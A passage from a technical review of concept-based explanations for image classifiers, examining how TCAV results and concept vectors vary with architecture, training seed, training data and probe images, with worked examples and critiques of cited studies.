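| Best match on MS COCO | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

By this count, all the layers lie in roughly the last quarter of the backbone, and the two studies no longer conflict much. The positions still differ too much for one network's value to locate the exact layer in another. An analyst who applied YOLOv5's value of 0.78 to Faster R-CNN would look at module 12 or 13, but the best match was in module 15. Modules also contain different numbers of convolutions, so counting another way would give somewhat different positions.

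The heat maps provide mixed evidence. Between SSD and YOLOv5, similarity was highest along the diagonal, where layers have the same relative position. But this heat map also includes layers after the backbone, and some of those in YOLOv5 combine activations from several depths. In MobileNetV3, the backbone of Faster R-CNN, two separate groups of layers, one near the start of the list and one in the middle, resembled the same layers of the other networks, so relative depth can't identify a unique matching layer there. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way MobileNetV3's blocks pass information on.

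Searching a range of layers in each network is therefore safer than fixing one relative depth in advance. The analyst can select the layers using one set of images and measure the similarity using another, to avoid choosing a match by chance.

### Concepts that come from one of the networks

A further problem is that the labelled concepts in both studies of the detectors came from YOLOv5. Mikriukov and colleagues used ICE to find patterns in three of its layers, picked those that people could recognise as legs, heads and torsos, and cut out the matching image patches, rather than starting with an independent list of body parts. The four face concepts for the second measure also came from YOLOv5.

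The stability comparison could favour YOLOv5 because the patches came from three of its layers. Its most stable layer was one of them, so the images were selected partly because that layer responded to them. But this can't fully explain YOLOv5's stability. Another of the three layers had the lowest run consistency of the ten tested in YOLOv5, at 0.859, and SSD reached nearly the same maximum stability with patches selected without using SSD.

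The second measure can show that SSD and Faster R-CNN respond to concepts found in YOLOv5, but it can't reveal a concept that those two share and YOLOv5 lacks. The first measure extracts patterns from each network separately, so its matches on the portraits are better evidence of shared concepts. Extracting concepts from each detector in turn and testing them in the other two would show whether the second measure's similarities depend on which detector supplied the concepts. If they depended strongly on that choice, the present results would overstate how much the three architectures have in common.

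## What changes when a network is retrained or trained on other data?

Developers who update a classifier usually change both the training images and the training seed. If an explanation then changes, either could be the reason. Retraining on the same images with different seeds shows how much the explanation varies by chance. The effect of new data can only be identified by comparison with that variation.

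### Do separately trained networks learn the same channels?

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early study of what changes when the same architecture is retrained. Four networks similar to AlexNet were trained on ImageNet from different random weights. They were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%.

Li and colleagues compared the same layer in two networks by correlating the activations of every channel in one with those of every channel in the other over ImageNet's validation images. Correlation ignores a channel's scale, and comparing all pairs means that channel order doesn't matter. They then paired the channels in two ways. The first matched each channel with its most correlated partner in the other network, even if several channels shared a partner. The second used each partner only once and maximised the total correlation.

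Both methods matched most channels to the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of channels for the same purpose. If one network has six channels for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated channel.

Many channels had no one-to-one partner with a correlation above 0.5:

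| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels without a partner | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

These channels need not represent anything that the other network lacks. Suppose a channel is the sum of $k$ uncorrelated channels of the other network, all with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Its correlation with each of them is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma \cdot \sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

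For five channels this is 0.45, so the channel would count as having no partner, although the five together predict it perfectly.

Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels gave reasonable predictions. In the second, an average of 2.5 channels predicted nearly as well as all 256. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of channels cover the same subspace in both networks but divide it differently. In the last three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not say why. The fitting may have failed, since Godfrey and colleagues later joined separately trained networks at most layers with little loss of accuracy.

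*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar overlap for 40 networks trained on small photographs. In the last layer of simple convolutional networks, the activations from different training runs were roughly rotated copies of one another. A rotation aligned the activations less well in early layers and in ResNet-18. Concepts stay readable after a rotation, as in the rotated AlexNet, but the cosine similarity between the old and new CAVs can take almost any value.

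Research has since expanded well beyond four networks. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* covers dozens of vision models and thousands of pairs of layers. According to the review in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), layers at similar depths correspond even under strict forms of matching, and one-to-one matching of units works better than chance.

### Ten seeds for each architecture

Matching channels doesn't show whether two networks group images in the same way. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks do in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, training each of three convolutional architectures ten times and changing only the initial weights. Two were small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the third was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

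Researchers fed the same 1,000 test images to each network and calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of images. This gives 499,500 distances per layer, with the image pairs in the same order for every network. The squared correlation between two networks' distances measures how similarly the networks arrange the images.

Agreement was high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44% in one of the small architectures and 71% in the other. In AlexNet it was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose again to 84% in the penultimate layer. Differences in performance can't explain the low agreement, since the ten networks with 44% agreement all had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%.

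Mehrer and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to images within the same category. When they averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between these averages, agreement in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. So the networks arranged categories such as dogs and ships in much the same way, but differed in how they arranged individual dogs. This suggests that a concept that matches a category, such as "dog", should survive a new seed better than one that divides a category, such as "ruler" among photographs of malignant lesions. They did not test labelled concepts of this kind.

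The 44% figure also depends on the distance measure. Agreement in the same layer was 74% with Euclidean distance (the length of the difference between two activations) instead of correlation distance. Theiss and colleagues showed that networks computing the same function can have almost uncorrelated distances, so low agreement is only weak evidence that the networks would need different explanations.

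Training made the networks diverge. Agreement between them was high after the first pass through the training images and fell as accuracy improved. Dropout reduced this divergence. At a dropout rate of 60%, agreement in the last layer was 65%.

### An explanation that changes sign

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested directly whether TCAV results survive retraining. They used a small convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms. Its filters slide along the signal over time, and it has an initial convolution followed by four blocks. The data came from 84 recordings of about a day each, cut into ten-second windows. For patients not used in training, the network scored a window with fibrillation higher than one without in 97.6% of random pairs.

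The three concepts were irregular timing of heartbeats, the proportion of abnormal beats, and how close a window is to a change of rhythm. The labels came from the dataset's annotations. Jennah and colleagues used logistic regression to train 200 CAVs per concept at the outputs of the second, third and fourth blocks, drawing a new sample of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without for each CAV. They compared the TCAV scores with those of 200 CAVs trained on random labels.

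Windows with fibrillation have more irregular heartbeats, so a CAV for irregular timing might simply represent fibrillation. To check this, Jennah and colleagues retrained the CAVs on only the windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine combinations of concept and depth kept their sign and significance. Of the other three, one changed sign, one became significant and one stopped being significant.

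They then trained the network four more times, changing the initial weights and the order of the data but not the split between training and test patients, and repeated the analysis with this check in place. Here is the result for distance to a rhythm change at the earliest depth:

| Training seed | 42 (reference) | 123 | 7 | 999 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of influence | + | − | − | − | + |

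All five results are statistically significant. The positive result for seed 42 had also passed the check for fibrillation, so a team that trained only this network would have had good reason to believe it. With seed 123 instead, the same team would have been just as confident in the opposite conclusion.

### How strict is the rule for a reversal?

Jennah and colleagues count a result as replicated if it is significant in the same direction in all five networks. They call it a reversal if it is significant in the reference network and significant in the opposite direction in at least one retrained network. They treat all other results as inconclusive. By their count, three combinations replicated, four reversed and two were inconclusive.

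One of the three replications doesn't meet this rule. For distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth, the results were significantly negative in the four retrained networks but not significant in the reference network. Applying the rule strictly gives two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results.

Under this rule, one network with the opposite result is enough for a reversal, while a replication requires the results of all five to agree. Still, none of the four reversals depends on a single unusual run, because in each of them at least two networks were significantly positive and at least two significantly negative. If a reversal required three networks with the opposite result, two of the four would remain according to the published signs, although Jennah and colleagues mention only one.

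The word "significant" needs more care. With 200 CAVs per network, even small effects pass the test. If the scores of individual CAVs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the concept's mean score and the null score has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{200} + \frac{0.1^2}{200}} = 0.01 .$$

If the null score is 0.5, a mean score of 0.53 in one network and 0.47 in another would count as a reversal, although neither network responds strongly to the concept. The table of results by seed lists only directions and significance, so readers can't tell such cases from a change between 0.1 and 0.9.

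Five networks are also too few to show that a sign is reliable. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, all five would still agree one time in 16. Even when all five agree, the 95% lower bound on the share of training runs with that sign is only 55%, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$.

Both combinations that replicated under the strict rule were at the earliest depth. This fits the finding by Mehrer and colleagues that networks diverge with depth, but nine combinations in one small network are weak evidence. Jennah and colleagues present their study as proof that reversals can occur, not as an estimate of how often they do. It covers one architecture, one set of recordings and three concepts, and image classifiers may behave differently. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports a related effect in vision transformers. In one setting, networks tended towards one pattern of explanation,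 but one of three seeds produced the inverted pattern.

### New images from the same categories

Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on two separate sets of images from the same CIFAR-10 categories, and agreement between the networks fell about as much as it did with new initial weights. Training on a different task can change the concepts more, as the comparison of networks trained on places and on ImageNet showed.

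Neither experiment shows which property of the data matters. Nicolson and colleagues varied a single one, the association between "red" and "triangle", in the simple version of their synthetic Elements dataset. They trained one network on each of three versions:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
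- In the third, all red objects are triangles and all triangles are red.

Several concept activation vectors (CAVs) were trained for each concept in each network, and the cosine similarities between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs were averaged. In the first network, the two concepts had no positive association. In the second, the average similarity was slightly positive. In the third, it was almost as high as the similarity between different CAVs for "red".

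This is an example of entanglement. By the formal definition of Nicolson and colleagues, a vector $v_1$ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

$$a_2^+ \cdot v_1 > a_2^- \cdot v_1$$

for every activation $a_2^+$ from an image with the second concept and every $a_2^-$ from an image without it. A single exception breaks the definition, so average cosine similarity is a more practical measure of gradual change.

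Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. An object can have only one colour, so a CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

### Why "red" seems to matter for striped triangles

A class that depends only on stripes and triangles should not respond positively to "red". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for this class across several layers, but in the second, "red" also had high scores.

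A small calculation shows how this can happen without the network using colour. Imagine a layer with two channels, one giving the share of objects that are red and the other the share that are triangles. Assume that all permitted combinations of colour and shape are equally common. The analyst finds the vectors by difference of means, comparing images in which all objects have the concept with random images from the same version of the dataset:

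| Dataset version | Vector for "red" | Vector for "triangle" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination | (0.67, 0) | (0, 0.75) | 0 |
| Only triangles are red | (0.89, 0.67) | (0.22, 0.67) | 0.82 |
| Red and triangle always together | (0.86, 0.86) | (0.86, 0.86) | 1 |

In the second version, every image of red objects also shows triangles, so the vector for "red" includes the triangle channel. If the class score depends only on that channel, with the gradient (0, 1), its sensitivity to "red" is 0.67 with this vector and 0 with the vector from the first version.

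The two channels in this example never change, so the rising similarity comes entirely from the images used to find the vectors. The same may be partly true of the real experiment. Nicolson and colleagues generated the probe images from combinations that occur in the dataset, which suggests that the "red" images for the second network showed only red triangles. In the third version, the probe images for "red" and "triangle" would then be the same kind of image, so their CAVs would have to match in any network. Testing all three networks on probe images from the first version would show how much the training data alone contributed.

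Nicolson and colleagues give a separate reason to doubt that the second network relies on red. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network recognised all of them. A network that required red would have missed the green and blue triangles.

However, red could still contribute to the score. In the second version, a striped red object is always a striped triangle, so a network could use red stripes as additional evidence without making mistakes on such data. Images of striped red squares, which never occur in training, would show whether it does. If they received a higher score for "striped triangles" than striped blue squares did, the network would be using colour.

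### Removing the most influential training images

The Elements experiment changes how concepts occur together in the entire training set. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) instead examines whether a network's concept depends on a small number of training images. It uses ResNet-18 networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet, and the networks reached about 45% accuracy.

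One concept was "snakes", defined by ImageNet's 17 snake classes. The other was "high-low frequency", a transition between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. The experiment had three steps:

1. Konz and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds and, for each one, a linear classifier that detects the concept in a chosen layer.
2. With TRAK, a method for tracing predictions back to training data, they estimated how much each training image contributed to the classifier's predictions. They averaged these estimates over the validation images.
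3. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the networks and fitted new concept classifiers with the same probe images as before.

The influential images varied with depth. For "snakes", they were mostly pictures of whole snakes in the deeper layers and snake-like textures in an early layer. For "high-low frequency", they included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching on a baseball.

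Removing these images did not change how well the new classifiers detected either concept, even though 10,000 images were roughly 8% of the training set. The same was true when Konz and colleagues limited how many entries of the activation each classifier could use. They conclude that networks learn a concept from many images rather than a few special ones. The influence estimates support this, because they were similar for most images.

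They also describe the concept's location as unchanged, but after removing images they tested only the third of the network's four stages, where both concepts had been easiest to read on average. The concept was still readable there, but another layer might have become a better place to read it. They also did not compare the CAVs by cosine similarity, so a concept classifier that needs the same number of entries as before may use different ones.

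The tests could also have missed small changes. For "high-low frequency", the validation set had only 20 images, so each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points. The "snakes" classifiers had 170 validation images, but they were trained on all 2,187 snake images in the original training set, including any that Konz and colleagues had removed before retraining the network. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise snakes from activations that contain enough visual detail, even if the network has learned less about snakes. Alain and Bengio classified digits well using activations from a network with random weights. Fitting the same classifiers to an untrained ResNet-18 would show how much of their accuracy depends on the network's training.

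### The same readability with a different effect

A concept can stay readable despite sign changes like those in the electrocardiogram study and overlapping vectors like those in Elements. In the earlier example, stripes raised one of two channels and brightness affected both, which gave the CAV (1, −0.83). The table compares that network, A, with a hypothetical network B that differs only in the later layers.

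| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | (1, −0.83) | (1, −0.83) |
| Gradient of the zebra score | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 88% | 88% |
| Effect of adding stripes | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity along the CAV | −0.67 | 1 |

Adding stripes raises the zebra score equally in two networks that differ only in how strongly they respond to brightness. Their measured sensitivities to stripes nevertheless have opposite signs, because the concept activation vector (CAV) gives brightness a negative weight. If retraining also reorders the channels, the CAV changes direction, but the concept can be decoded just as accurately.

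This might explain some of the reversals that Jennah and colleagues found, because logistic regression can produce such vectors and many properties of a heartbeat vary together. Repeating the analysis with difference-of-means vectors on the same five networks would test this. If the signs then agreed, the networks would mainly differ in their response to other properties. If the signs still disagreed, retraining would have changed the effect of the concept's typical activation pattern.

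If the sign for "ruler" changes after an update, the developer of the skin-cancer classifier will find it hard to attribute the change to the new images without training each version with several seeds. Suppose the sign is positive in all five networks trained on the old images and in two of the five trained on the new ones. If the version made no difference, randomly dividing these seven positive and three negative signs into two groups of five would still produce a split at least this uneven one time in six.

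## How far does the result depend on the images used to probe the network?

An explanation of the same layer in the same network can change when the analyst uses different images. Drawing more random images makes a concept activation vector (CAV) more repeatable, but its direction depends on the kind of images used. Images that show a concept usually have other things in common too, and the images without it determine what the concept is contrasted with.

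### Striped compared with what?

In the introductory example, striped images had the mean activation (5, 4) in the first two channels, and random photographs had (1, 1). Suppose the first channel responds to stripes and the second to fur, and the striped images all show zebras and tigers. The difference of means gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of stripes and fur. If the analyst instead compares the striped images with unstriped animals such as horses and lions, whose mean is (1, 4), the fur component cancels out and the CAV is (1, 0).

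Changing the striped pictures has a similar effect. The last column shows what happens to a "brown bear" score with the gradient (−1, 2), which falls with stripes and rises with fur:

| Images with stripes | Images without stripes | CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (5, 4) | Random photographs (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Animals (5, 4) | Plain animals (1, 4) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Fabrics (5, 1) | Random photographs (1, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 |
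| Fabrics (5, 1) | Plain animals (1, 4) | (0.8, −0.6) | −2 |

In the first row, stripes seem to be evidence for a brown bear. The second and third rows give the right direction because the two groups of pictures differ only in stripes.

A narrower contrast can also be useful. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs, which compare "striped" with pictures of dots and meshes, and used them in many of their experiments. The sensitivity then shows whether moving from dots or meshes towards stripes raises the zebra score. A CAV based on random photographs measures something different, although an analyst might label both vectors "striped".

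Kim and colleagues also suggest sorting other pictures by their similarity to the CAV to find out what else the concept images have in common. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, possibly because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the probe images. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape a CAV to match the activation and calculate the length of the vector of channel entries at each position, which they call the spatial norm. When the concept appeared on only one side of the probe images, the norms were high on that side. They then tested the class "striped triangles on the left" in a version of Elements where some classes depend on position. A CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from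 the null score. An analyst whose probe images had stripes only on the right could wrongly conclude that the class doesn't depend on stripes.

### One network, two collections of images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the probe dataset matters for a real network. They explained a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, trained on the Places365 collection. Their two probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. They applied three methods to each:

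- A simple baseline predicts the network's output from the concept labels of an image. It is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small.
- Network Dissection gives each channel the label that best matches its active area.
- The third method trains a CAV for each concept in the penultimate layer.

The baseline explained ice hockey arenas by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards when it used ADE20k, and by playthings and roads when it used Pascal. For cornfields, only the Pascal explanation included dogs. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the most important concepts, up to five per explanation, for ten randomly chosen scenes. In eight of the ten scenes, the ADE20k and Pascal lists share exactly one concept (counting "shelf" and "shelves" as different), and in the other two they share none.

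Network Dissection labelled 123 channels with both ADE20k and Pascal, and the two labels were very different for about half of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 such channels in the main text and 69 in the supplement. Channel 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The comparison leaves out channels that passed the threshold with only one dataset, so it may understate the disagreement.

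A channel might get two labels because it responds to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this unlikely, because only 7 of the 69 channels passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 for both labels within one dataset. However, a rare concept can fall below this threshold even if the channel detects it perfectly. Each channel is active at 0.5% of positions, so if pool tables cover 0.01% of the pixels in a dataset, a channel that covers every pool table has an IoU of at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Channel 239 may therefore respond to both pool tables and horses, if Pascal has few pool tables and ADE20k has few horses.

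The CAVs also differed greatly. For 32 fairly common concepts, the mean cosine similarity between the ADE20k vector and the Pascal vector was 0.087. Some examples:

| Concept | Separability in ADE20k (AUC) | Separability in Pascal (AUC) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| Chair | 90.5% | 89.6% | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
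| Mean of all 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

The AUC is the share of random pairs in which the classifier scores the image with the concept higher than the image without it. The two vectors for "sofa" each detect sofas well in their own dataset, yet they are almost at right angles. The layer has 512 channels, so the cosine similarity between two random vectors would typically differ from zero by about 0.044. Only 14 of the 32 similarities are more than twice that.

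It is less clear what these low similarities mean for the explanations. Accurate classifiers can have quite different normals, so it would help to know how well the Pascal vector detects sofas in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues also didn't compare CAVs from two halves of the same dataset, which would have shown how much of the difference is estimation noise. They compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show how often a concept's influence would change direction.

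### How well do the probe images suit the network?

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. In the examples they show, Pascal's bedroom pictures are mostly close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. A CAV for "bed" trained on Pascal could therefore partly represent sleeping cats as well as beds.

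They also propose a test of how well a probe dataset suits a network. They reset the network's final layer and retrain it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions, keeping all earlier layers fixed. If the probe dataset covers the network's training images well, the new layer should come close to the old one. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the original predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier tested on images similar to its training data, it matched 89.3%.

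The gap between ADE20k and Pascal may be partly due to dataset size. With 60% of the images used for training, ADE20k provides about 32 images per scene class and Pascal about 17. Repeating the test with a random half of ADE20k would separate the effect of dataset size from that of the images themselves.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images similar to the training data, and conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those used to produce it. Labelling more concepts would help with missing ones, but it makes explanations harder to follow. When people were asked to find an explanation's concepts in a photograph, they recognised 72% of those present if the explanation listed 8 concepts and 57% if it listed 32.

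### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower, we would expect it to be good at recognising toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18. They measured average precision, which is high if images with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts could be compared. The median was lower for concepts (7.6%) than for the scene classes (37.5%). For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

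Ramaswamy and colleagues then examined ten scenes with a method that breaks a prediction down into concept vectors. Each scene's five most important concepts included at least one that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). They argue that such explanations may be wrong and that only easily learnable concepts should be used.

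However, the comparison puts concepts at a disadvantage to classes. The scene scores come from a network trained on those scenes, whereas a concept classifier may have been trained on little more than ten positive examples, using a network trained for another task. Using a network trained on places made no significant difference, but the shortage of examples remains.

A class can also be easier to recognise than any of the concepts it depends on. If five independent clues each point to the right answer 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A network could similarly recognise a bathroom by combining weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub. Poor learnability is therefore a good reason to distrust a concept's vector, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept.

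### Medical concepts in a melanoma classifier

The subtle patterns doctors look for in skin lesions are much harder to capture with probe images than stripes are. Nicolson and colleagues tested their melanoma classifier with 12 medical concepts from derm7pt, a dataset of skin lesions labelled by experts. The labels record, for example, whether streaks in a lesion are regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues added labels for three possible confounders, which are features of the photograph unrelated to the disease: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 CAVs for each.

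| Concepts | Images without the concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random | 50–65% |
| Medical | Labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random | 80–90% |

With two groups of equal size, guessing gives 50%, so some medical CAVs hardly detected their concept at all. Part of the problem may be that random images of skin lesions can also show the concept. If a share $q$ of them do, their mean activation is $q\bar{x} + (1-q)\bar{z}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean with the concept and $\bar{z}$ the mean without it. The difference of means becomes

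$$\bar{x} - \big(q\bar{x} + (1-q)\bar{z}\big) = (1-q)(\bar{x} - \bar{z}) .$$

If a fraction $q$ of the random images contain the concept, the concept vector keeps its direction but gets shorter, so noise affects it more. Even a perfect detector would then reach an accuracy of only $1 - q/2$. The concept would have to appear in 70% of the random images to lower the accuracy to 65%, so its presence there is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

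The TCAV scores nevertheless looked convincing. Irregular and atypical patterns had high scores for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect, and the scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers. The scores were also similar for both kinds of negative images. The significance test does little to rule out misleading scores, because all 30 CAVs use the same 70 concept images. If those images share a skin tone or a type of camera, the CAVs can differ consistently from random ones without representing the medical concept.

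Nicolson and colleagues then compared the CAVs with one another. With "absent" images as negatives, concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with all others. With random images as negatives, this pattern disappeared. They suspect that the pattern arises because the two concepts share negatives. They conclude that the CAVs don't represent their labels and that neither set of medical TCAV scores can be interpreted.

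The low accuracy supports this conclusion better than the similarity does, because two correct CAVs can be similar simply because regular and irregular streaks share the features of streaks. Suppose one channel measures how visible the streaks are and another how regular they are. If regular streaks give (2, 1), irregular ones (2, −1) and lesions without streaks (0, 0), the two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.6 although both are correct. To find out whether irregularity matters, an analyst should compare irregular streaks directly with regular ones, which gives the direction (0, −1).

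The confounders were easier to detect, but that doesn't mean the network relies on them more. For dark borders, the spatial norms were high mainly at the top of the image, so Nicolson and colleagues flipped the probe images at random, horizontally and vertically. Accuracy improved for all three confounders and more of the TCAV scores became significant. The results remained fairly inconclusive, with weak evidence that the network is sensitive to dark corners and results for rulers that still conflicted between layers.

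### Can altered images make the vectors sturdier?

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, try to improve CAVs by altering the images before training the classifier. They shift each pixel of an image $x$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score $s_k$ of the class the network already predicts:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla s_k(x)\big) .$$

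Soni and colleagues do this to both the concept images and the negatives, which are random noise rather than photographs. This should push the two groups further apart. They also average the vectors of ten classifiers trained with different negatives. In a second version, they replace the negatives' activations with vectors at right angles to all the concept images' activations.

They tested how well the vectors retrieve images from the right classes, such as two species of shark for "fins" and two kinds of cat for "tail". The table shows the percentage retrieved, with the standard deviation over 50 random seeds:

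| Network | Concept | Standard CAV | Altered images | Altered images, right-angled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Fins | 18 ± 11 | 77 ± 3 | 80 ± 3 |
| VGG16 | Tail | 52 ± 21 | 81 ± 6 | 67 ± 13 |
| ResNet18 | Fins | 44 ± 19 | 62 ± 6 | 67 ± 12 |
| ResNet18 | Tail | 67 ± 15 | 77 ± 4 | 73 ± 7 |
| AlexNet | Fins | 37 ± 22 | 65 ± 11 | 66 ± 8 |
| AlexNet | Tail | 42 ± 15 | 60 ± 5 | 47 ± 11 |

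A third concept, "fur", also improved, but the published figures for VGG16 and AlexNet are identical in every entry, so one set is probably a copying error.

Averaging alone could explain much of the gain in stability. If the ten classifiers' errors are independent and retrieval scores vary roughly in proportion to them, averaging would reduce the standard deviation for "tail" in VGG16 from 20.9 to 6.6, close to the reported 6.4. A comparison with the average of ten standard CAVs would show what the altered images add.

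For explanations, altering the images has a more serious drawback. If the shift changes the activation by $\delta$, the class score changes by approximately

$$\nabla h_k(a) \cdot \delta \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i}\right| ,$$

which is never negative. Pictures of fins that the network classifies as sharks thus become more shark-like, and so does the vector for "fins". This helps to retrieve sharks, but it also tends to raise the measured sensitivity of the shark class to "fins", whatever role fins actually play.

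The method also can't correct a poor choice of concept images. If all the pictures of fins show blue water, the altered pictures still do, and a vector for "water" would retrieve sharks as well as a vector for "fin". Using 50 seeds doesn't expose this problem, because the seeds change the negatives but not the concept images. The analyst would need pictures of fins out of water, or pictures of sea without fins among the negatives.

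### Is the concept missing, or are the images unsuitable?

When a CAV detects its concept poorly, the network may lack the concept or the probe images may be unsuitable. Trying the same images in another network, and other images in the same network, helps to tell these apart:

| Same images, another network | Other images, same network | Likely reason for the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The inspected layer doesn't represent the concept in a form a linear classifier can read |
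| Fails | Succeeds | The first probe images are unsuitable |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The network represents the concept, but not as these images show it |
| Fails | Fails | Undecided: the labels may be unreliable or the concept too subtle |

The second network should be likely to represent the concept. For the melanoma classifier, it could be a network trained directly on the experts' labels for streaks and vascular structures. If that network also failed on new lesions, 70 images would probably be too few, or the labels too inconsistent, to draw any conclusion about the melanoma classifier. The success with rulers shows only that 70 images are enough for an obvious concept.

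### Using the same images for two networks

With a common probe dataset, two networks are tested on the same concept images, negatives and labels, so a difference between their explanations can't be due to different pictures. But a flaw in the dataset can still affect the two networks differently. If the striped pictures all show animals, the networks may seem to differ in how they represent stripes when they actually differ in how they respond to fur, as with brightness in the earlier example.

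A common dataset also can't match the training data of both networks if they learned from different kinds of images. Suppose the old version of the skin-cancer classifier learned from clinical photographs and the new one from phone pictures. Clinical photographs of rulers would suit the old version better. If the new version's CAV is less accurate, the developer can't tell whether this is because the network represents rulers less well or because it wasn't trained on clinical photographs. Retraining the final layer on the probe images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, would show whether those images suit one version much better than the other.

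The developer could also test both versions with two probe datasets, one of clinical photographs and one of phone pictures. If, with both datasets, rulers raise the malignancy score in the old version and lower it in the new one, the type of photograph is unlikely to be the reason. The reversal could still come from something that appears alongside rulers in both datasets, such as a larger lesion.

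## Are automatically discovered concepts reproducible?

Concept discovery spares the analyst from collecting pictures of a concept, but the analyst still has to choose the layer, the images and the number of patterns to extract. Most discovery algorithms also start from random values, so a second run on the same network can produce a different list of concepts.

### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds the concepts of one class at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier, as follows:

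1. Take 50 training images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Bring each segment to the network's input size, with grey around it, and record its activation in a late layer.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.
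4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that come from too few images or have too few segments.
5. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and calculate its TCAV score.

People found the clusters coherent. When about 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. When asked to describe a concept in one word, an average of 56% of participants gave the most common word or a synonym. But these tests used the output of a single extraction, so they don't show whether a second extraction would find the same clusters.

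The fourth step gives some reason to doubt that the concepts are reproducible. The 50 images yield up to 7,250 segments, of which at most 1,000 remain. The rules for dropping clusters also have sharp cutoffs. A cluster of 60 segments stays only if they come from at least 13 of the 50 images, so replacing one image could add or remove a concept in the explanation.

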